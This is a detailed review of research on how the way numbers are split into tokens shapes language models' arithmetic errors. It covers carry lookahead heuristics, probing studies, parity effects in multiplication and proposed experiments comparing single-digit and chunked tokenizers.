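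The accuracy for each digit matters most for inferring an algorithm. In networks that used whole numbers throughout, the units digit was wrong in 14.3% of answers and at least one digit was wrong in 14.7%, so nearly every wrong answer had a wrong units digit. The units digit was also the least accurate in all five checkpoints. With column addition it should be the most accurate, because it never depends on a carry. The pattern would fit a network that estimates the result's size and is often slightly off, although Baeumel and colleagues don't report how large the errors were.

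The networks that read the question as digits and wrote the answer as a whole number were most accurate on the units digit. They also had to produce the whole answer in a single pass, so that requirement alone can't explain why the units were so weak in the other networks. The question's split seems to have changed which digit failed as well as how often. This comparison is less secure because these networks made few errors, most of them from one of the five checkpoints.

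### What the networks have worked out before they write

Baeumel and colleagues also propose a "minimal computation hypothesis", which holds that a network computes what it needs for its next token and has no direct incentive to compute more. They tested it with linear probes, simple classifiers used to predict each digit of the result from the network's internal state at the equals sign. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

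When the units came first, the probes recovered all three digits in networks that wrote whole numbers but only the units in networks that wrote single digits, as hypothesized. The whole-number result is not very surprising, because the last layer has to determine the whole token, and therefore all its digits. The single-digit result is more informative because it shows that these networks had not yet computed the later digits in a form that a simple classifier could decode.

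A more flexible probe did recover some of the later digits in the middle layers of networks that read each number in the question as one token but write the answer one digit at a time. The signal disappeared by the last layer, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the probe was partly doing the addition itself. The internal state contains the operands, so a sufficiently flexible probe can learn to combine them.

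In the usual order, the first digit can depend on carries from the columns to its right, as the 6 in 347 + 253 = 600 does. Training still rewards only the 6 at that point. Baeumel and colleagues distinguish here between what the loss rewards and what the task requires. They predicted that later digits would become easier to recover in networks that wrote single digits, and they did:

| Question (answer in digits) | Second digit, units first | Second digit, usual order | Third digit, units first | Third digit, usual order |
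|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

The second digit was easier to recover than the third, as expected, since a carry into the first column always comes directly from the second. Baeumel and colleagues compare this with larger models that look only one place ahead. They suggest that such models may be brittle because nothing in the loss requires them to work out carries completely, but they leave this for later work. But among their own best networks, all those that wrote digits in the usual order reached 100% accuracy on the test sums, so they had learned to handle carries even though the loss rewarded this only indirectly.

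The need for a carry explains only part of the increase. Some tens digits are more likely than others depending on whether a carry occurred (0 is common after a carry and 9 is common without one), but the best guess from that information alone would be right slightly less than 20% of the time. Guesses made from the networks with whole-number questions were right 69% of the time, so those networks must have worked out much more of the sum than the carry.

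The difference between the two rows also shows that the question's split, not just the answer's, affected how far ahead the networks calculated. Both groups wrote single digits and used the same learning rate, and most of their seeds were the same. Yet the probes recovered the second digit more than twice as often when the question used whole numbers. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because both groups reached 100%. Perhaps when 347 arrives as one token, adding the whole number at once is easier for a network than extracting one column.

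Probes measure only what a particular classifier can decode. As Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge, a digit that a probe can't recover may still be present in another form.

### Why the GPT-3.5 result need not conflict

Singh and Strouse had earlier found that GPT-3.5's accuracy improved much less when it wrote only its answers in R2L chunks than when it also restated the question that way. This seems at first to contradict the importance of the answer's split, because if that split were decisive, changing it alone should have been enough.

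But the two studies changed different things. Baeumel and colleagues varied the size of the tokens during training, with padding that kept all numbers aligned. Singh and Strouse varied the alignment of the tokens in an already trained model, and both formats used chunks of up to three digits.

This difference affects what a network has to do with a mixed format. In the small networks with digit questions and whole-number answers, the answer always depended on the same six question tokens, and each token always had the same place value, so the network could learn one fixed way of combining them. When GPT-3.5 received 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 and had to answer 11|,|831|,|536, the last answer token depended on digits from the last two tokens of each operand. With nine-digit operands, it would have depended only on the last token of each. The model therefore had to regroup the digits differently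 depending on the length of the numbers.

The small networks also trained on millions of examples in their format, while GPT-3.5 was given at most eight in the prompt. So a small improvement from R2L answers in GPT-3.5 doesn't rule out a large effect from how answers are split during training.

This reconciliation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. A good test would apply the two-by-two design to chunk direction instead of token size. The researcher would train four networks on longer sums and split the question and the answer separately, each either L2R or R2L. For two seven-digit operands, the alignment would be as follows:

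| Question | Answer | With a final carry | Without a final carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2R | L2R | Misaligned | Aligned |
| L2R | R2L | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| R2L | L2R | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| R2L | R2L | Aligned | Aligned |

If only the answer's split matters once a network has trained on its format, the two networks with R2L answers should do equally well. If alignment between question and answer still matters after training, the one with R2L questions should do better. Of the two networks with L2R answers, the one with L2R questions should then do better on sums without a final carry. That reversal would rule out the possibility that R2L questions are simply easier to read.

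### How far the result extends to larger models

Baeumel and colleagues argue that their reasoning applies at any scale, since every model trained to predict the next token has a loss based on that token. They acknowledge that they can't predict how large the effect would be in practice, because they tested only small networks on three-digit addition. Large models normally use one tokenizer for both question and answer, so comparing them can't separate the effect of how the question is split from the effect of how the answer is split. This also limits a 2025 study in which Baeumel and colleagues found that models with multi-digit tokens have different digit circuits from a model with single-digit tokens.

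Some evidence suggests that larger models cope better with coarse output. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on an artificial language with three characters. In one version, the model received each character together with the two before it as a combined token. In another, it had to predict the next three characters as a single token. Combined input helped models with 2.4 million and 85 million parameters. Combined output made the smaller model worse and the larger one better.

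The networks that Baeumel and colleagues trained are close in size to the smaller of these models, so the difficulty with whole-number answers might shrink with scale. But the comparison is loose because three characters can form only 27 combinations, whereas a three-digit token can have 1,000 values. Huang and colleagues also kept only the first of the three predicted characters, so their models made as many forward passes with combined output as without it. This design isolates the effect of the training target better than the addition experiment does, but it doesn't show what happens when a model has to complete a whole number in one pass.

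Later training may also change the results. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward a model for a correct final answer instead of each token. A model that writes out intermediate steps can also spread the work over many passes before it gives a result. Baeumel and colleagues exclude both cases from their claims, so their results apply most directly to models that answer immediately and least to reasoning models.

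### How often papers report how models split numbers

To find out whether researchers take these differences into account, Baeumel and colleagues searched four major language-processing conferences from 2024 and 2025 for papers with titles containing "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic". They kept the 120 papers that tested language models on mathematical or numerical problems. They then searched each one for "token" and checked whether it mentioned how the models split numbers.

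| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| States how the models split numbers | 11 |
| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without saying so | 83 |
| Tests only one of the two types, without giving a reason | 20 |
| Includes a model with an undisclosed tokenizer, so the type is unclear | 6 |

Of the 11 papers that mention how numbers are split into tokens, only three compare models with different tokenization schemes and discuss what this means for the comparison. Four test only one type of scheme, two train their own models, and two mention the issue only as background or motivation. None of the 11 considers that the split also determines what the model has to produce in each forward pass.

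The survey probably understates how often papers mix different schemes, because it has only two categories. GPT-2's plain BPE and Llama 3's L2R chunks both count as multi-digit tokenization, although they split long numbers very differently. So some of the 20 papers that test only one type may compare models that would make different errors. The title search will also have missed relevant papers, and Baeumel and colleagues note that their manual checks may contain mistakes.

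Baeumel and colleagues don't claim that tokenization changed the conclusions of all 83 papers. In some, the effect may be negligible, particularly if the models wrote out their steps and the numbers were small. But readers can't judge this without knowing how each model splits numbers. They recommend that papers report this alongside a model's size and training data, and that researchers, where possible, compare models that split numbers the same way.

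## Comparing error patterns across models with different tokenizers

Researchers who can't train new models have to compare existing ones, which differ in more than their tokenizers. Such a comparison can rule out tokenization as the cause of an error pattern more easily than it can show that tokenization is the cause. If models with single-digit tokens and models with multi-digit tokens miss the same carries, neither way of splitting numbers is needed to produce those errors. If only the single-digit models miss them, the split is one possible cause, but so are differences in training data, size and general skill at arithmetic.

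| Models compared | All show the pattern | Only some show the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokenizers | Neither split is needed to produce it | The split may be the cause, but so may data, size or skill |
| Same tokenizer | No evidence about the split | The split is not enough to produce it |

A shared error pattern is informative only if it is specific, since two models can both get the fourth digit wrong for unrelated reasons. The number of model families also matters more than the number of models. The three models with single-digit tokenizers in Bie and colleagues' error study all came from Google, so they were closer to one observation than to three.

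### Carries that depend on more than the next column

*The Lookahead Limitation*, which appeared in February 2025 and in a fuller version that November, is the best-developed case of a pattern shared across tokenizers. In it, Baeumel and colleagues state the one-place lookahead heuristic for any number of operands. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column and k the number of operands. The largest carry that can come into that column is c = ⌊9k/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The model then picks at random between two estimates of the carry out of it:

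⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c)/10⌋

With two operands, c is 1, so the estimates differ only when t is 9, as for the hundreds digit of 246 + 155 = 401.

To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 three-digit sums. The sets differ in how a carry reaches the hundreds digit. The table shows how often each model got that digit right. Mistral and Gemma 2 use single-digit tokens, while Llama 3 uses three-digit tokens.

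| Carry into the hundreds | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| None, but the units carry into the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| From the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| From the units, through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
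| None, but the tens digits sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

The single-digit models had trouble in the last two rows, exactly where the heuristic predicts. The first version of the paper tested the older Gemma 7B instead of Gemma 2 and found the same dip, to 81% and 86%.

But these models did too well for a strict one-place lookahead. A model that ignores the units can't distinguish the sums in the last two rows, so its scores on the two sets should add up to about 100%. If it always carries, it scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, and if it guesses, it scores about 50% on both. The actual scores add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B, so all three models must have made some use of the units. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to carry when unsure, which could explain why its two scores differ but not why both are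 high.

The models also tended to write 391 instead of 401 and 400 instead of 398, as if the later digits were chosen to keep the answer close to the correct total. Column addition with one bad carry would give 301 and 498. Someone who counted wrong digits by column would therefore attribute these mistakes to the tens and units, although they began with the carry into the hundreds.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested the heuristic on sums of up to 11 numbers, where more columns are ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28 and the incoming carry could be anything from 0 to 3, so the heuristic picks a carry of 2 or 3 and starts the answer with 8 or 9. For k operands with random digits, where k is at most ten, it should get such a digit right with probability of about 1 − (k − 1)/20, or 85% for four operands. The paper's figure of 87.8% again treats all column sums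 as equally likely. Mistral and Gemma 2's accuracy on the first digit declined as predicted, but fell below the prediction for eight or more numbers. This is weaker evidence than the five sets, since longer lists should be harder under almost any account.

### The same weakness in a model with chunks

Llama 3 writes 401 as one token, so it has to compute every carry before it writes anything, and its perfect scores in the last two rows indicate that it can. These scores on three-digit sums don't establish that the weakness is peculiar to single-digit models, because the comparable case for a chunked model is a carry that comes from outside the token it is writing.

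Baeumel and colleagues tested this with their six-digit sums, where the thousands digit ends the first token. They used 100 sums without carries, 100 with a carry from the hundreds into the thousands, and 100 in which the carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, as in 111382 + 111634 = 223016. For the 8B model, accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on the last set. The table shows the share of correct digits for the 70B model.

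| Carry into the thousands | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 (thousands) | Digit 4 | Digit 5 | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 77% | 79% | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| From the hundreds | 66% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 78% | 76% |
| From the tens, through the hundreds | 65% | 72% | 48% | 63% | 69% | 74% |

The lowest figure is where the heuristic predicts it, in sums that misalignment can't affect. The heuristic explains the rest of the table less well. A model that looks one place ahead should handle a carry from the hundreds easily, yet accuracy on the thousands digit fell from 79% to 67%. With 100 sums per set, that difference could be chance. The 70B model also got more than a fifth of the digits wrong in sums with no carries. Baeumel and colleagues don't explain this, but it suggests that many of the failures were unrelated to carrying.

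The six-digit test also has no counterpart to 256 + 142, where the tens digits sum to 9 and nothing carries. Without such sums, Llama 3's drop would be consistent with either guessing or missing carries from far away. Sums such as 111342 + 111634 = 222976 would supply the missing case.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested are limited in this way, "regardless of tokenization and size".

 

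The evidence supports the narrower claim that models can have difficulty with carries from beyond the next column whether they split numbers into chunks or single digits, and that the split determines which digits are exposed to this difficulty. GPT-3.5, from a second model family that uses chunks, provides some support because its off-by-1 errors also fell almost entirely on the last digit of a token. Similar errors could still have different causes in different models. Baeumel and colleagues looked for the neurons behind the lookahead only in Gemma 2 9B, which uses single digits.

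### Carry errors near whole-number thresholds

The scores above 50% make sense if the models do use the later columns, but imprecisely. *The Shape of Addition* describes such a model in terms of carry potential, whose whole-number part is the correct carry. With three operands, carry potential can exceed 2. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the carry potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

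The paper assumes that the model's internal estimate of this number contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers noise that pushes the estimate below the whole number beneath it, and the second covers noise that pushes it past the next one. With σ = 0.05, the error rate is practically zero at 1.51, about 2% at 0.90 and about 34% at 0.98.

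The main experiments tested Qwen3 4B, which has single-digit tokens, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The best-fitting curve had σ ≈ 0.05 and accounted for 80% of the variation in error rates. An appendix adds small networks trained only on addition and two more language models, Qwen3 8B (σ ≈ 0.05) and Gemma 3 4B (σ ≈ 0.07), so the pattern is not peculiar to Qwen. But both added language models also use single-digit tokens, so the results can't show whether multi-digit tokens would change the pattern. The paper leaves that question to future work.

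The two sets that Mistral and Gemma 2 did poorly on both lie close to 1, the threshold for a carry. The carry potential is 1.01 in 246 + 155 and 0.98 in 256 + 142. It is about 1.02 for the thousands digit of 111382 + 111634, so noise could also explain Llama 3's drop.

One error printed in the paper fits noise but not a one-place lookahead. Qwen3 4B added 651507672825, 369229089834 and 294552136401 and wrote 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. The first wrong digit, in the millions place, is too large by 1. The digits in the next column to the right sum to 7, and with three operands the incoming carry is at most 2, so looking one place ahead rules out a carry. At this carry potential, 0.90, noise should occasionally cause a carry. The zeros that follow resemble the change from 398 to 400 in the other study.

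Pairs of sums could distinguish between the explanations, though a single error can't. The table gives one pair for models that tokenize each digit separately and a matching pair for models that tokenize digits in chunks. In the second pair, the critical column comes just after the token boundary.

| Single-digit model | Model with chunks | Carry potential | One-place lookahead | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
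| 251 + 150 = 401 | 111510 + 111500 = 223010 | 1.01 | Easy | Hard |
| 251 + 140 = 391 | 111510 + 111400 = 222910 | 0.91 | Hard | Fairly easy |

If both types of model found the sums in the first row harder, noise near a threshold would be a pattern shared across tokenizers.

### A pattern found mainly in one family

Multiplication is the opposite case, because the parity effect in Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits does not appear in other model families. Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from products of one-digit numbers to a three-digit number times a four-digit number. These included every product of two two-digit numbers. Each prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign.

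Each wrong tens digit was checked for correct parity. In 47 × 38 = 1786, the correct tens digit is 8, so the wrong answer 1766 has the correct parity and 1776 does not. Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one, so a wrong digit picked at random would have the correct parity 44.4% of the time.

| Model | Tokens for numbers | Products correct | Wrong tens digits with correct parity |
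|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Single digits | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Single digits | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Single digits | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Single digits | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chunks of three | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The result for Qwen3.5-2B is based on 3,542 wrong tens digits, so it isn't chance. The effect also depends on the column. In the units column, 89.8% of wrong digits had the correct parity, but 79.1% would be expected just because most products are even and the model mostly outputs even digits there. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by 1, which reverses the parity.

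The three Qwen models all split numbers into single digits, but the rates at which they preserve parity range from 67.9% to 92.7%, so something besides single-digit tokenization has a large influence. Accuracy doesn't explain the range, because the 0.8B model got more products right than the 2B model but showed a much weaker effect. Comparing only Qwen3.5-2B and Llama would miss this variation and suggest that single-digit tokens preserve parity.

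There is also no obvious reason why the effect should need single-digit tokens. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the models represent numbers partly by their remainders, and simple remainders are enough to find the parity of the tens digit. For 47 × 38, the operands leave remainders of 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Multiplying these gives 6, so the product leaves a remainder of 2. Its units digit is 6, from 7 × 8 = 56. A number that ends in 6 and leaves a remainder of 2 must have an even tens digit. This method uses the last two digits of each operand, which a multi-digit token supplies together, and requires no carries. It is unknown whether Qwen does anything like this.

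### Forcing Llama to use single digits

Bolton and colleagues tried to separate the effect of tokenization from that of model family by putting spaces between the digits, so that Llama received each digit as its own token. The parity effect still didn't appear, but they note that accuracy, at 25.0% across all products, may have been too low to reveal it.

If Llama misread the format, its wrong digits are poor evidence about how it multiplies. Low accuracy alone is not a convincing reason to discount them. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the correct parity.

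The token limit may have distorted Llama 3's result. The models could write at most ten new tokens, and Llama 3's tokenizer treats a space before a digit as a separate token. A six-digit answer with spaces between the digits takes at least 11 tokens, so it would be cut off. About a quarter of the products in the set have six or more digits. A cut-off answer has the wrong digit in the tens place, which would push the parity rate towards chance. Bolton and colleagues don't say whether Llama put spaces in its answers. The paper also gives 25.0% both for the spaced test and for Llama's entry in the main results, so it's unclear whether that entry describes the model with its usual chunks.

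Spaces can also change the computation itself. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small networks to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out steps. Three networks trained with spaces between the digits got 78%, 80% and 89% of products right, while the one trained without spaces got 1%. Both formats gave each digit its own token. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. They trained only one network without spaces, but the gap is far larger than the spread among the other three.

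Llama had no such training, so spaces might have hurt its performance instead. Either way, adding spaces changed the number of forward passes and the familiarity of the format, as well as how the numbers were split into tokens. A cleaner test would give Llama single-digit tokens directly, let it write only single-digit tokens, remove the ten-token limit and include a few worked examples.

Changing the tokens at test time can't give Llama a method that it might have learned by training on single digits. Tokenization could therefore still be the cause even if a clean test found a parity rate at chance.

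### Gemma as a second single-digit model

Gemma 4 E2B is more informative than the spaced test because it tokenizes numbers into single digits by default. Its parity rate of 44.0% suggests that single-digit tokens are not enough to produce the effect.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that low accuracy may explain this result too, since Gemma was close to guessing on the longest products. But Gemma got 40% of the products of two two-digit numbers right, which is better than Qwen3.5-2B did on the three-digit products where its parity effect was strong. These two-digit problems make up about 4,900 of Gemma's roughly 12,000 wrong answers. If Gemma had preserved parity on them as often as Qwen3.5-2B did, and had guessed on everything else, its overall parity-preservation rate should have been around 60%. Calculating parity rates for each problem size would confirm this and require no new experiments.

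The networks that Satariyan and colleagues trained support the same conclusion. They represented numbers as single digits, and their remaining errors were almost always off by 1, which reversed the parity. But those errors were concentrated in the thousands and ten-thousands places, and Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the ten-thousands place were also mostly off by 1. The networks' errors don't show what would happen in the tens place.

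Only Llama's result bears on whether the effect requires single-digit tokens. That result can't answer the question, because it comes from just one model that groups digits into chunks, and the model's accuracy is low.

### The test that would decide

Adding more existing models would help at first. If a model that splits numbers into multi-digit chunks preserved parity as strongly as Qwen3.5-2B, it would show that single-digit tokens aren't necessary for the effect. Families that changed their tokenizer, such as Llama 2 and 3 or DeepSeek-V2 and V3, are good candidates, although each new version also had new training data. If no model with multi-digit chunks showed the effect, the way numbers are split would become a more likely cause, but other differences between families could still explain the result.

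Settling the question would require training matched networks on the same products, some with single digits and some with aligned three-digit chunks, much as Zhou and colleagues did with base 10 and base 1000. Each version needs several seeds, because the spread among the Qwen models suggests the effect may vary between training runs. The comparison should use checkpoints with equal accuracy on two-digit products and tally the parity of the wrong tens digits separately for each problem size.

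If the single-digit networks preserved parity with every seed and the chunked networks never did, single-digit tokenization would be responsible, at least in networks of that size. If both preserved parity, single-digit tokenization would not be needed for the effect. If networks with the same tokenization preserved parity with some seeds but not others, the difference between Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance in training rather than to their tokenizers.

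## Checking the explanation against the model's internal activity

GPT-3.5's token probabilities didn't show why it wrote a wrong fourth digit in a long sum. The digit may not have been available when the model formed its second answer token, as Singh and Strouse suggested, or the model may have had the information it needed and combined it wrongly. Both explanations predict the same wrong answers, so a researcher has to examine the internal activity of an open model to tell them apart.

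Probes, the simple classifiers that Baeumel and colleagues used on their small addition networks, can show that information is present in the model's internal state. To show that the model uses that information, researchers can do an activation swap, replacing part of the state with the matching part from another problem.

### Whether wrong answers hide the right digit

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity contains the correct digit even when its answer is wrong. Gemma 2 2B got 3,329 of 319,972 three-digit sums wrong, and all but one of those answers had a wrong hundreds digit, which is the first digit the model writes. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal state at the equals sign, using 800 sums. In the last layers, the best probes predicted the correct hundreds digit more than 90%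 of the time. Since the model had got about half of the 800 sums wrong, these probes must have identified the correct digit for roughly 80% or more of the wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were adding the operands themselves by probing layer 5, where each operand digit was already decodable with 88% to 100% accuracy. The correct sum became decodable only in much later layers, so the probes were probably not doing all of the addition. They concluded that the state contains partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes learn to refine. Probes could also exploit a regular bias in the model. For example, if a model usually carries when its state leaves the carry uncertain, a probe could learn to detect those states and subtract 1.

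*The Shape of Addition* separately tested the column sum and the carry, which together determine each digit. Qwen3 4B got about 86% of digits right when adding three ten-digit numbers. Rebuilding each digit from a probe's estimate of the column sum and the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum and a probe's estimate of the carry raised it to only 90.5%. This result falls between the two accounts, because the column sum was mostly available even in wrong answers, while the carry was present but imprecise.

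The correct answer can't always be decoded from a model's internal activity. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) could decode the correct product for only 26.3% of the multiplication problems answered incorrectly, compared with 73.9% of those answered correctly, even though decoding it from any layer counted as a success.

### How models store the digits of a number

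Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found evidence that models recover the individual digits of a multi-digit token. They first examined the errors Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers. The totals were all below 1,000, so the model writes each as one token. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit.

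For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. If it stored each number as one slightly noisy quantity, its answers should cluster around 833. Levy and Geva suggest that the model acts as if it had misread a digit. A carry error could also explain 823, since the units sum to 23 and carrying 1 instead of 2 lowers the tens digit by 1. It couldn't explain 633, because only 1 carries into the hundreds. Scattered errors are evidence of digit-by-digit processing but don't show which step failed.

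The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It got 6% of pairs wrong when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. Pairs closer in value were not consistently harder to compare.

To examine the stored numbers directly, Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit position. Each probe maps a digit t to a point on a circle:

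(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. On average across layers, they recovered every base-10 digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which uses single-digit tokens. Accuracy was below 20% for most other bases and below 1% for predicting the whole number at once.

About half of these numbers have four digits, so Llama 3 splits them into two tokens, such as 123|4. Levy and Geva probed only the last token. Their high accuracy means the state at 4 must usually also contain the digits of 123.

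They then tested whether the model uses these representations. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, turning 375 into 325. When they did this in prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An intervention that treated the number as a single quantity succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit representations evidently affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests the model also stores the number in other ways.

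### Changing one digit of a one-token answer

A model that stores digits separately may not add them separately. In *Modular Arithmetic* (August 2025), Baeumel and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B does. They searched for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231, and grouped them by column.

They illustrate the swap with 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. Copying the activity of the units group from the second sum into the first changes the first answer from 578 to 573, replacing only the units digit with the one from 773. The model still writes 573 as one token.

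In tests on 200 pairs of sums, the swap changed the answer exactly as intended in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These rates are all somewhat favourable, because Baeumel and colleagues reported results for the best of seven cut-offs for deciding which neurons belonged to a group. The groups were also not fully separate. Swapping the units group in the 8B model raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but also raised the probability of an answer with both the tens and units changed by 11 points.

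None of these sums had a carry. Baeumel and colleagues then copied the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the copied activity usually changed the units digit without adding the carry to the tens. The model probably works out carries elsewhere. If so, it could get every column's digit right before carrying and still give a wrong answer, much as Qwen3 4B did.

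Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, looked very different at the equals sign, where it has to write only the hundreds digit. From layer 28, when information about the operands had reached that position, the hundreds group made up 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer. The tens group was large for four layers and then shrank sharply. Baeumel and colleagues found no units group, which fits the finding that probes in their small trained networks recovered mainly the digits the next token required.

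Even so, Gemma can't be ignoring the units, because its scores on sums with a carry from the units were too high for that. Baeumel and colleagues searched for the groups using sums without carries, where the units never affect the hundreds digit, so neurons that detect a carry from the units would have had nothing to respond to.

The difference between Llama and Gemma can mislead anyone testing availability. A probe for the units digit at the equals sign should succeed in Llama but may fail in Gemma, even when both models go on to answer correctly, because Gemma doesn't need that digit yet. The tokenizer determines where each model forms the digit, so the researcher has to probe each model at that point.

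### A procedure or a collection of rules

Nikankin and colleagues interpreted the internal evidence differently, concluding that the model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They used swaps to rank neurons by their effect on the answer, and found that about 200 neurons in each later layer of Llama 3 8B, or 1.5% of the layer, accounted for most of the model's performance. They could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180". Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

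In a comparison of 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong answers had more neurons whose rules applied to the problem, on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct result. This suggests that the model combined its rules badly rather than lacking the rules it needed, although the difference was small.

Baeumel and colleagues replied that some of these rules may be parts of the digit groups. In the hundreds group, they found a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999, which amounts to detecting a 9 in the hundreds place. In the units group, they found one that responds to even results. Their comparison covered only the most digit-sensitive neurons, and they call it preliminary. This explanation also doesn't account for every rule, since a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 depends on both the hundreds and tens digits.

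The two studies selected neurons differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues kept the few neurons with the largest effect on the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues kept every neuron that was sensitive enough to a column's digits, about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B. A large group organized by column could contain a few influential neurons that each follow a partial rule.

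Nikankin and colleagues' evidence comes from operands and answers that each fit in one token. They acknowledge that their conclusions might differ for models with single-digit tokens, because methods such as column addition depend on separating a number into digits.

### What changes when a number spans several tokens

The swaps in Llama 3 don't explain errors in numbers like 830|208|0. When an answer is one token, as in these experiments, the model doesn't have to keep a leftover digit for the next token, and the operand and answer chunks can't be misaligned. The swaps also provide no evidence about the three-digit cycle in longer sums. How numbers are split into tokens may even change how a network represents them, as it did in the addition networks that Fu and colleagues trained.

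Štefánik and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, though only for numbers that a model reads. They placed numbers of two to six tokens in ordinary text and probed the last token of each in a small Llama model. The probe recovered the chunk just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the chunk five places back.

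A seven-digit operand has only three tokens, so information about all its digits may well reach the last token. If so, misalignment errors are less likely to come from losing part of an operand. The digit left over from adding the first pair of chunks could still be missing, because the model has to compute it.

The results also depend on the choice of probe. A general-purpose method for decoding internal states recovered the preceding chunk only about half the time, and Štefánik and colleagues show that the method itself caused this low recovery rate.

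### Probing the same sum under two splits

The most direct test would be to look for the fourth digit of the same sum in the model's internal activity under both splits. No study published by December 2026 seems to have done this. Llama 3 8B would be a suitable model if it makes the same kind of error as GPT-3.5. The researcher would collect sums like 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 that the model gets wrong at the fourth digit with L2R chunks and right with R2L chunks.

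The fourth digit of the answer, 3, is a column sum of 2 plus a carry of 1. It belongs to the second answer token whether the answer is split as 118|**3**15|36 or 11|8**3**1|536.

The researcher would give the model the correct first answer token, 118 or 11, and probe the state from which it predicts the second. Without this step, the model might write 118 even after a question in R2L chunks. Separate probes for the column sum, the carry and the finished digit would distinguish several explanations for an L2R error:

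| What the probes find in the L2R state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No column sum (2) | The digit left over from the first chunks is unavailable |
| The column sum, but no carry (1) | The model has lost or misjudged the carry |
| Both ingredients, but not the digit (3) | The model has not combined them |
| The finished digit | The model has computed it but fails to write it |

The R2L run would test the probes. The model writes the correct digit in that run, so the information must be present. A probe that can't find it there is too weak to show that it is missing from the L2R run. Probing the early layers, as Sun and colleagues did, would help reveal whether a probe was adding the operands itself.

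Swapping activity between runs could then test whether the model uses the information the probes find. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) provides a partial template. The researchers took problems that Llama 3 models solved in one format, such as Python code, but got wrong in another, such as a word problem. Copying the activity of shared arithmetic neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

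However, Naganna and colleagues copied activity from layer 16 onwards, where probes can already decode the answer. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found that from layer 17, replacing the state at the last token was enough to make Llama 3 8B give the answer to a different sum. Copying activity from these layers may therefore have supplied the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

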